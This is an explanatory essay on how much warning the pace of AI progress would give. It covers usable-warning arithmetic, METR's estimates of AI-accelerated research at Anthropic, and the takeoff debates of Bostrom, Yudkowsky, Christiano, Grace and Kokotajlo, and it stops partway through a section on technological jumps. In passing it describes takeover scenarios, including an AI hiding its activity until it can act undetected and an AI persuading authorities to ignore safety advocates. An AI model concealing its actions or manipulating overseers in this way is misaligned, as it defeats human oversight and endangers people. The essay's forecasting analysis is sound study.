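# How Much Warning the Pace of AI Progress Would Give Before Transformative Change

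## What warning means and how the pace of progress sets it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly in recent years, and researchers disagree about how much notice governments, companies and the public would get before it changed society on a very large scale. Lead time is the time from the first observable sign of a coming change to the change itself. It matters because most ways of preparing, such as passing a law, training inspectors or expanding vaccine production, take months or years and help much less if they come late. The question became more pressing in late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that people who study catastrophic risks from AI used to place their worst fears perhaps a decade away and now place them within the next few years, though most still do not expect such extremes within months.

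A capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing working software or finding a flaw in a computer network. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems' capabilities. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Compute is the processing power and hardware that developers need to build and run AI systems. Transformative change is change caused by AI on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Authors measure it in different ways. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some look for a tenfold acceleration in economic growth and others for the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work.

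### Pace and reasoning speed

People who call AI "fast" may mean the pace of capability progress, which is how quickly the best systems become more capable, or reasoning speed, which is how quickly a single system produces an answer. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, a system that thinks 50 times faster than a person may have reached its ability over many years of gradual improvement.

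How long operators have to respond during an incident depends on how fast the AI reasons. An AI agent working at 50 times human speed gets through a skilled intruder's eight-hour day in under ten minutes, so the people defending the network need alarms and automatic cut-offs. The pace of AI progress determines how long institutions have to write the rules and install the alarms before an incident, and a faster cut-off does not give them more time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for watching pace in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, and that outsiders struggle to see the rate because most research happens inside the companies.

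Faster AI labour can speed up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better and faster AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems.

Figures from Anthropic show that the link between faster labour and faster progress is loose. In the second quarter of 2026 the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, on standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. Staff who used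 Anthropic's most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet since October 2025 the company's combined benchmark scores have grown only about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). These figures cover different people and periods, and the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so the comparison is rough. Still, a large increase in the speed of labour seems to have produced a much smaller increase in the pace of progress. Experiments need compute, and a training run can take three months or more however fast the researchers work.

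The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. It is the best public estimate of a real change in pace, but it covers tasks that are easy to score. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must rely on METR's judgement. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Rodriguez adds that when each new model arrives sooner, developers have less time to check its safety before it starts helping to build the next one.

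### The arithmetic of usable warning

Lead time overstates what decision-makers can use. They need some of it to accept what the signs mean, and more of it to act. Recognition delay is the time from the first observable sign until decision-makers accept its meaning. Response time runs from that acceptance until an effective measure is in place. What remains is usable warning:

**usable warning = lead time − recognition delay − response time**

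Suppose the first clear sign of a dangerous capability appears 24 months before the capability itself. Officials take 9 months to agree that the sign is real, then 18 months to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. Usable warning is 24 − 9 − 18 = −3 months, so the agency opens three months after the capability arrives. If the pace of progress doubles and officials take just as long, lead time falls to 12 months and usable warning falls to 12 − 9 − 18 = −15 months.

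Lead time halves here for a simple reason. The foundation Open Philanthropy published a model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having large effects to far exceeding human ability. The model treats the length of takeoff as roughly a distance divided by an average speed, where the distance is the gap in capability between the starting point and the end point. The same reasoning applies to any sign and any change that sit at fixed places on the scale of capability. If pace rises by a factor of *k*, then

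**usable warning = (lead time ÷ *k*) − recognition delay − response time**

With METR's estimate of 1.9 for *k*, the 24 months shrink to about 12.6, and usable warning is roughly −14 months. The ends of the confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give −11 and about −18 months. Usable warning is therefore negative across the whole interval, but this calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that benchmark scores measure the distance to a dangerous capability in equal steps.

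Quicker recognition alone would not be enough for the officials in the example. At the doubled pace, they would still be six months late even if they accepted the evidence on the day it appeared, because the response takes 18 months and they have 12. A slower pace would help them much more, because at half the original pace, lead time is 48 months and they finish with 21 to spare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used much the same reasoning in September 2026 when he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

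The example assumes that recognition and response take as long as they did before, however fast AI improves. This looks about right for legislation. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, includes a policy response lag of one to three years for new transfer programmes and tax changes, which need legislation, administrative machinery and political agreement. When AI displaces workers quickly in the model, only central-bank policy and automatic stabilisers (payments such as unemployment benefit that rise without a new law) act in time. The new programmes come too late to prevent the first crisis, but they can still make it shorter and shallower. A negative usable warning therefore means that a measure misses the onset of the change, though it may still help afterwards.

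AI could also shorten the response in other fields. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence in computer security could move at similar speeds, because both are mostly digital. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. Their main remedy is to prepare before the sign appears, so that less work is left to do afterwards.

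Recognition delay is harder to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy supplies a recent case. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in an August 2026 risk report it judged that its models had not reached it. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, nearly four months passed before an outside reviewer first said publicly that it might have happened, even though Anthropic had the data all along and had invited the reviewers in. A four-month delay is tolerable when the lead time is 24 months, but it would use up a third of a 12-month lead time.

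### Four possible end points

So far "the change" has meant a single event, but decision-makers care about different events, and the warning period ends at a different time for each. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists when some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when organisations build the capability into widely used products and working routines. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

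The gaps between these stages can be long. American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold. They also point out that a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Which date matters depends on the decision. A security agency has to plan around the date a capability arrives, because a dangerous capability can do harm before anybody deploys it widely, while an education ministry can wait to see how the labour market changes.

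The gap between AI's capabilities and its impact may also change over time. The *Takeoff speeds report*, which Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2023, distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact and argues that either could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of the economy for decades. Or delays to adoption might shrink as systems improve, so that impact rises faster than capability. Davidson also warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do, in which case a government that waits for growth figures would get its warning late.

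A fourth end point may come before any visible transformation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defined it as the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this point of no return could precede the familiar milestones by years. In one of his examples, a company keeps a superhuman system contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger. In another, weaker systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown while safety research falls behind. Kokotajlo allows that people might also lose influence gradually over several years, in which case any single date is an approximation. This end point matters most for usable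 warning, because measures taken after it accomplish little.

One person's forecast shows how far apart these dates can be. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, and estimates separate gaps from AGI to later events. Adding the median gaps to the median date gives only rough dates for those events, but they are good enough for the comparison.

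| End point | Median gap after AGI | Approximate date | Lead time from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | none | 2034 | 7–8 years |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years | 2038 | 11–12 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 10 years | 2044 | 17–18 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 10 years | 2044 | 17–18 years |

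Many forecasters gave earlier dates than these by November 2026, but the gaps between the dates matter more here. On the essay's medians, AI surpasses the best human minds about six years before ordinary workplaces have handed half of their knowledge work to AI, so wide adoption would come too late to serve as a warning. The spread around the medians is also wide. The essay gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes less than three years after AGI, in which case a three-year plan that starts when AGI arrives would fail.

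The gaps are even larger in surveys about societal change. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on the full automation of labour only by 2116. Part of this 69-year difference comes from the wording of the questions, since framing alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years.

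If adoption takes as long as before, a change in the pace of progress also alters lead time to a capability by a larger proportion than lead time to its wide use. If a capability is 24 months away and organisations would then need 60 months to adopt it, doubling the pace cuts lead time to the capability by half, from 24 months to 12, but cuts lead time to wide use by only a seventh, from 84 months to 72.

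People disagree about warning largely because they expect different quantities among these to dominate. Some researchers expect little or no warning, because AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability in perhaps days or even hours, as the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes it. Others expect years of visible change first, with weaker systems altering the economy early enough for institutions to notice, correct their mistakes and coordinate. Chan and colleagues represent the view that automated AI research could compress the final years of progress into months or less, even after a long and fairly steady approach. Those who emphasise adoption argue that transformation would trail capability by years or decades, because firms, regulators and workers take up new technology at their own rate, as they did with electricity.

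## The case that warning would be short or absent

People who expect little or no warning think that machines would improve very fast once they could improve themselves, and that in the years beforehand people would not agree on what was coming. The view needs both claims. If everyone had accepted a decade ahead that a sudden change was coming, they would have had ten years to prepare.

The claim about speed goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the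 first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument leaves open how long the explosion would take. If each new design were much harder to find than the last, the machines might improve only slowly. Good also got the date wrong. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's judgement that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The miss shows that a person can describe the mechanism clearly without knowing when it will start, though it does not refute the mechanism.

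### How fast the last step could be

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave durations for the intelligence explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He measured from when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence to when it is far beyond that. The last column of the table uses the delays from the earlier example, 9 months to recognise a sign and 18 months to respond, and treats the arrival of human-level AI as the first sign.

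| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Adapt and respond as problems appear | About +18 years, if takeoff lasts 20 years |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond, but with little time to analyse or coordinate | −15 months, if takeoff lasts a year |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on preparations already in place | About −27 months |

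Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." He considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely, according to *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to one of his critics.

A simple ratio lies behind these classes. *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, gives it as

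**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement increases the effort going into the next, and growth can become self-reinforcing.

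Suppose that effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, and that its intelligence takes a year to double the first time. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) stays constant, every doubling takes a year, and ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, take ten years. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all ten take just under two years, with the last five taking about three weeks in total. If recalcitrance doubles each time, ten doublings take about a thousand years. The machine improves itself in all three cases, so self-improvement alone does not determine how much warning there would be, which depends mainly on recalcitrance.

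Bostrom's worked example assumes constant recalcitrance, meaning that the system stays equally hard to improve, and reaches infinite intelligence after 18 months. As MIRI points out, he did not mean the example as a forecast. He wrote that the assumption would fail as the system neared the physical limits of computing, if not sooner, and that treating intelligence as a single number was a simplification.

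AI might pass through the human range quickly because that range may be narrow. Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, places a dull person and Einstein close together on the scale of intelligence, with a much larger gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. People tend to picture the dull person near the bottom and Einstein near the top, but their brains share one basic design. Good (1962) had similarly argued that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby might cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that going from the baby to a "baby Newton" would add only a small percentage to the cost. If this is right, a machine that gained ability steadily might spend 20 years below the level of any human adult, looking plainly stupid to anyone who compared it with people, and then pass the most brilliant people within months.

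AI has not progressed evenly across abilities. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued from this unevenness that the final step to full human ability would be sharp. If that ability needs three traits and developers master them one after another, the first two will probably have improved to superhuman levels by the time a system gains the third. The first system to match people at everything will therefore already exceed them at most things. This is a good argument for a short last step, but it also implies that people would see superhuman performance in some fields well before then.

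Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are weaker. He suggests that a machine with human-level understanding and very fast reading could learn a great deal quickly once it had internet access, and that developers could buy it far more hardware. A participant in the reading group replied in *Superintelligence 6* that developers would already have used such easy gains to reach human level. This has proved true of reading, since companies trained language models on vast amounts of internet text while the models were still far below human ability. A more basic objection in the same discussion is that, to leave the rest of the world behind, a project would have to produce improvements about as fast as everyone else combined, and the book gives no numbers to suggest that one would.

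Bostrom also allows for the possibility that finding a single missing insight would suddenly carry a system past human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this grossly implausible, given some 60 years of slow but steady progress in AI, and adds that science and engineering do not work on a scale of hours or days. Past progress is an imperfect guide, because people did all of that research and the argument concerns research by machines. But machines also have to wait for experiments. While large gains depend on long training runs, a takeoff lasting only days is hard to imagine. A takeoff lasting a year is much easier to imagine, and with the delays in the table, even that would leave institutions 15 months late.

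### Why there might be no alarm

The table measures time from the arrival of human-level AI, so it leaves out the years before it. If people used those years well, they would be prepared even for a fast takeoff. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that people would not use them well, and begins with an experiment in social psychology.

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire as smoke began to fill the room. Students sat alone, in groups of three, or with two actors told to show no concern. Among those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with the actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups of real participants, even when the smoke was thick enough to make people cough. According to a psychology textbook from the college CNM, students on their own noticed the smoke in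 about 5 seconds, while the first person in a group took over 20. After four minutes, 75% of the lone students had reported it, but only 12% of the three-person groups (one in eight) had.

The effect is larger than it may look. If three people in a room had each been 75% likely to report the smoke, independently of the others, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups, but someone did so in only 38%.

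Yudkowsky explains the result as pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays outwardly calm while checking how the others react, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well. In his account, a fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that it has gone off and that everyone else knows too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This works even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

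Yudkowsky then argues that AI will never produce an equivalent signal before artificial general intelligence exists. His first reason is that a breakthrough can look remote even to the people about to make it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky writes that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. People outside the leading project are even less able to predict a breakthrough, because its timing depends on the most advanced knowledge in the field and they have only average knowledge.

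Researchers also can't rely on their sense of how hard the work is. Yudkowsky estimates that one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier. But companies pay their researchers to work on whatever is still difficult, so the job feels hard every year, however much is left. He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. The best systems then scored 50 to 60% on these schemas, and within months one had reached about 70%.

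Yudkowsky's last argument is that when a machine does something people believed required general intelligence, observers can conclude either that machines have become more intelligent or that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought. From Deep Blue's success, people mostly learned that chess is easier than it looks. Yudkowsky thought that the Go program AlphaGo showed more general progress, but he accepted that others could dispute this and that he could not prove them wrong.

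Later events support him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's), creating art and driving cars. AI systems achieved them all without wide agreement that AGI was near. The explainer also suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores for their systems. Informed people still disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive.

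The historical cases are weaker evidence. Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, and he grants that other people said "decades" when the answer was decades. Two anecdotes show that experts can miss a breakthrough shortly before it happens, but only a fuller record of forecasts could show how often they do. Even in Fermi's case, insiders had some warning, though the public had none, because he could see how to build the reactor three months before it ran.

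A reader of the essay illustrated what its argument assumes about progress with a 20-sided die rolled until it lands on 1. This takes 20 rolls on average, and after any number of failures a perfectly rational forecaster still expects 20 more, even just before the final roll. If AGI is waiting for a lucky insight, forecasts will behave the same way through no fault of the forecasters. If AGI comes instead from many gains that add up, as Paul Christiano and others who expect gradual change believe, the remaining distance shrinks and careful observers can track it.

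### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that people need an alarm. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) notes that in real fires, alarms often fail to make anybody leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke-room experiment, people stayed in their seats when the actors around them did, even though an alarm was ringing too. In another filmed test, people heard an alarm and waited for instructions, then left promptly when a person in a safety vest told them to go. This suggests that alarms work partly through authority. People follow a rule that somebody wrote beforehand, so they don't have to judge the danger or admit to fear.

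Grace also questions how much of the original result comes from embarrassment. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Those who believed they were the only listener took less than a third as long to react as those who believed others were listening too, even though nobody could see how the second group behaved. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or something else harmless. Other people's calm may therefore change what people believe as well as what they dare to say. This would make the problem harder to solve in the case of AI, because giving worried people permission to speak would not change the minds of people who have concluded that there is no danger.

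Her main evidence is that societies have acted on many risks without a decisive moment. Small groups of scientists were the first to worry about the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported their hypothesis, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. A few people also raised the first concerns about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms. Their concerns led to the Asilomar conference on its risks, although other scientists objected until the end. Even Hiroshima, perhaps the clearest signal about any technology, did not produce immediate agreement on what to do, since Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

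In Grace's account, concern spreads in steps, and each person who acts makes it less embarrassing for the next. One person casually mentions a smell of smoke, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. Evidence also helps, because people can cite it instead of relying on their own nerves. Grace's example is a survey she helped run, in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at about 5%.

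Events since 2017 support Grace's view that norms can shift. Yudkowsky predicted that heads of major AI groups would still be dismissing fears of catastrophe when AGI was nearly complete. By September 2026 the head of Anthropic was publicly asking his own industry to slow down, though no single event had made this acceptable. Yudkowsky also imagined late sceptics pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. Sceptics can no longer say this, though the disagreement continues.

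Grace's historical cases are less reassuring about speed. Scientists in the DNA debate could pause their own experiments while they argued, and the ozone layer thinned over years. A gradual build-up of concern works when the danger develops slowly enough for people to respond in time. Grace accepts that social pressure slows the response to risks, says this process is not obviously up to the challenge of AI, and suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late. Yudkowsky's claim that no sign will settle the matter for everyone still holds, but his further claim that people will therefore stay in much the same state of uncertainty until the end looks too strong.

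### Missing signs and disputed signs

"There will be no warning" can mean that no signs exist, or that signs exist but don't make people agree. Bostrom's fast takeoff is closest to the first meaning. Yudkowsky mostly argues for the second, saying that there may well be signs but people will always be able to argue about them. He also gives a substantial probability to a secret project that shows outsiders almost nothing until it succeeds.

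Institutions can be equally late whether a warning sign never appears or appears and is disputed for too long. The officials in the earlier example need 18 months to respond. If no sign appears before the dangerous capability does, their lead time is zero and they finish 18 months late at best. If a clear sign appears 24 months ahead but they argue about it until the capability arrives, recognition delay uses up all 24 months and they are again 18 months late.

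The remedies differ, however. When signs exist, officials can agree in advance which measurement will count and what they will do when it reaches a set value. If that eliminated the recognition delay, they would finish six months early. Grace recommends this approach, noting that people build fire alarms rather than finding them in nature. She suggests choosing measurable benchmarks early, before anyone has a reason to dispute them, and getting authorities to accept both the benchmarks and the precautions that should follow.

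Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is roughly this kind of alarm, and METR's doubts about the company's August verdict show how hard such alarms are to build. If it takes expert judgement to tell whether a threshold has been crossed, people may end up having the argument the threshold was meant to prevent.

Even a well-designed threshold doesn't help when there is nothing to measure. If transformative change came without signs, people would have only the defences they had already built, as Bostrom says of a fast takeoff.

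## The case that years of visible change would come first

Gradualists agree that AI could eventually transform the world, but they expect weaker systems to change it visibly for years beforehand. The economist Robin Hanson defended this view against Yudkowsky in a 2008 blog debate. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which each invention gave people something to build on. Mechanical gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. The world changed over a few decades, but nobody could point to the moment when it industrialised. Yudkowsky expected the change from AI to take between a few hours and a few years.

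Hanson also expected the first human-like machines to be copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so people now mostly argue about the version of gradualism that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects the visible change to last years rather than the decades Hanson expected. He calls this a slow takeoff, although it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. He also warned that people could easily waste those years by failing to prepare.

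### Why a slightly weaker system should come first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly weaker one that has almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. Competition gives developers a reason to build the weaker system. If a company could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, a rival could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that only transformed it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Developers would therefore put each advance to use as soon as it was profitable.

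Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI research. People now do most of the work of improving AI, at a rate that observers can roughly measure. As AI systems take over more of the work, their contribution grows until it equals the human one. He expects the impact of AI to take about a year to double at that point. Later doublings might take six months and then three. The first doubling could take seconds only if AI contributed very little until it was already vastly faster than people, and he sees no reason to expect that. His argument allows for explosive growth, but only after a period of noticeable acceleration.

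### Yudkowsky's counterexamples

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay. Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

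Yudkowsky's main example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but they have had far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so easy improvements in those abilities had not been made. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to hire salespeople, then sees sales leap when it finally does. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems and would not leave such an easy improvement unmade for long.

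Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small change in brain design still gave humans abilities in many fields at once, and that AI researchers might come across a similar change. He is right that the example shows such a jump can happen. But it is weak evidence of how often jumps happen when thousands of people are already searching for improvements, and Christiano's argument depends on that frequency.

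Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagree about AlphaGo. Christiano thinks it jumped ahead because a large laboratory entered a field that individual programmers had led, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects companies to be investing trillions of dollars in AI before it becomes transformative, which would leave fewer neglected ideas to exploit. Yudkowsky doubts that the money would go to the right research. He compares it to military research before the atomic bomb, when governments spent heavily but put hardly any of the money into atomic bombs.

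Even if the decisive idea came from an unfashionable approach, there might still be some warning. A reply to *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argues that a new method would probably work first on a huge computing cluster, so somebody would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's graphics chip.

Yudkowsky's more serious challenge to the idea of warning is that weaker systems might exist without visibly changing much. For example, a company might build a true self-driving car, but regulators might take years to approve it, and the same technology could end the world in that time. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would also have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Progress could also be steady on some underlying scale but have uneven effects, as when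 a steadily improving machine crosses the narrow range of human intelligence that Bostrom describes.

Christiano finds it unlikely that every country would block new factories, robots and solar panels. He also offered to make gradualist predictions about any measure of impact Yudkowsky chose, such as revenue or the jobs AI does. They struggled to find anything to bet on because Yudkowsky expects fairly ordinary economic growth until a sudden end. Several more years of smooth progress would therefore do little to settle the argument.

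Christiano made one forecast that could have proved wrong. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants to improve in small steps until they greatly sped up programming. The growth in Anthropic's code output fits this well. Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't be surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years, so the result counts modestly in Christiano's favour.

### The output-doubling test

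To make "slow takeoff" testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 25 years.

If the prediction comes true, the four-year doubling will start at least four years before the one-year doubling does. But nobody would recognise a four-year doubling in its first month. In the 2021 debate, Christiano suggested a single year of 10% world economic growth as a simpler sign, and admitted that it might come too late to help. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of what Christiano predicted, as long as it wasn't a recovery from a pandemic.

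A model Christiano used in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how late this sign might come. Suppose AI can replace human labour completely, so that world output is AI output plus human output. In the table, human output grows by 3% a year, while AI output triples each year in one case and quadruples in the other. In both cases, year 5 is the first year in which world output doubles. The last row subtracts the earlier example's 9 months for recognition and 18 months for response.

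| | AI output triples each year | AI output quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| World growth in year 1 | 6% | 4% |
| Year 2 | 10% | 5% |
| Year 3 | 23% | 12% |
| Year 4 | 52% | 36% |
| Year 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Total growth over years 1–4 | 119% | 67% |
| Christiano's prediction | Correct | Wrong |
| Lead time from the end of the first 10% year to the start of year 5 | 24 months | 12 months |
| Usable warning | −3 months | −15 months |

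Officials who waited for a year of 10% growth would be late even in the world that Christiano calls slow. Watching AI revenue, which he thinks is probably the biggest uncertainty, would give them much more warning. If world output were $100 trillion at the start of year 1 and AI companies earned as much as their systems produced, their revenue would pass $1 trillion about 51 months before year 5 in the first case and 35 months before it in the second. Usable warning would be about 24 months in the first case and 8 in the second. Actual revenue could be a weaker signal because, as Yudkowsky points out, competition can keep a company's earnings well below the value of what it sells.

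Christiano guessed in the same reply that AI revenue was growing two to four times a year, a range that includes both columns of the table. He raised his estimate that his prediction would fail from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though he expected most such failures to be near misses. He gave less than a 10% chance to the kind of much more abrupt change that Yudkowsky's side expects. Growth could be slower than the model implies for several reasons, including that people and AI may produce more together than separately and that computers take time to build. It could also be faster, because AI companies might use half of their systems to improve AI.

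The economic record mostly supports the prediction. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. One, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, coincides with the start of agriculture. Data from that early are sparse, but this exception is a problem for gradualists because the agricultural revolution is one of the few past changes on the scale they are discussing.

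### Losing control before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo was the corresponding author of that historical check, but he considers world output a poor warning sign. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, though perhaps from different ones and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Their AI also has to cost less than the workers it replaces. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but it might be able to make one political faction dominant.

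A dangerous AI might need to achieve even less than that. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, it only has to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the small group of people who want more safeguards. In another, rival powers keep their best systems off the market, so growth stays normal while the danger increases. He accepts, though, that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return.

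Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world growth did not speed up much until about 1850. Christiano replied that the leading countries were already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly twice the world rate. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened his example. Britain's early growth also suggests that anyone using growth as a warning should watch the leading economies, because world figures would hide an early acceleration there.

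Christiano also argued that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation could affect the economy before a much better one replaced it. This is plausible for software but less so for anything that needs new factories. Kokotajlo was not persuaded and still thought most of the risk lay in scenarios where humans lose control first.

The objection weakens the case for gradualism less than it may seem to, because in most of these scenarios weaker AI systems still appear before the decisive ones. People could notice these weaker systems by testing their abilities or following what companies earn from them. Kokotajlo himself thinks the share prices of AI companies would be a better sign than world output, though not a great one.

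### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides in these debates choose historical examples that suit them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count jumps in technological progress more systematically. The researchers collected suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, found a measure of progress for each, such as the length of the longest bridge, and compared every new record with the previous trend.

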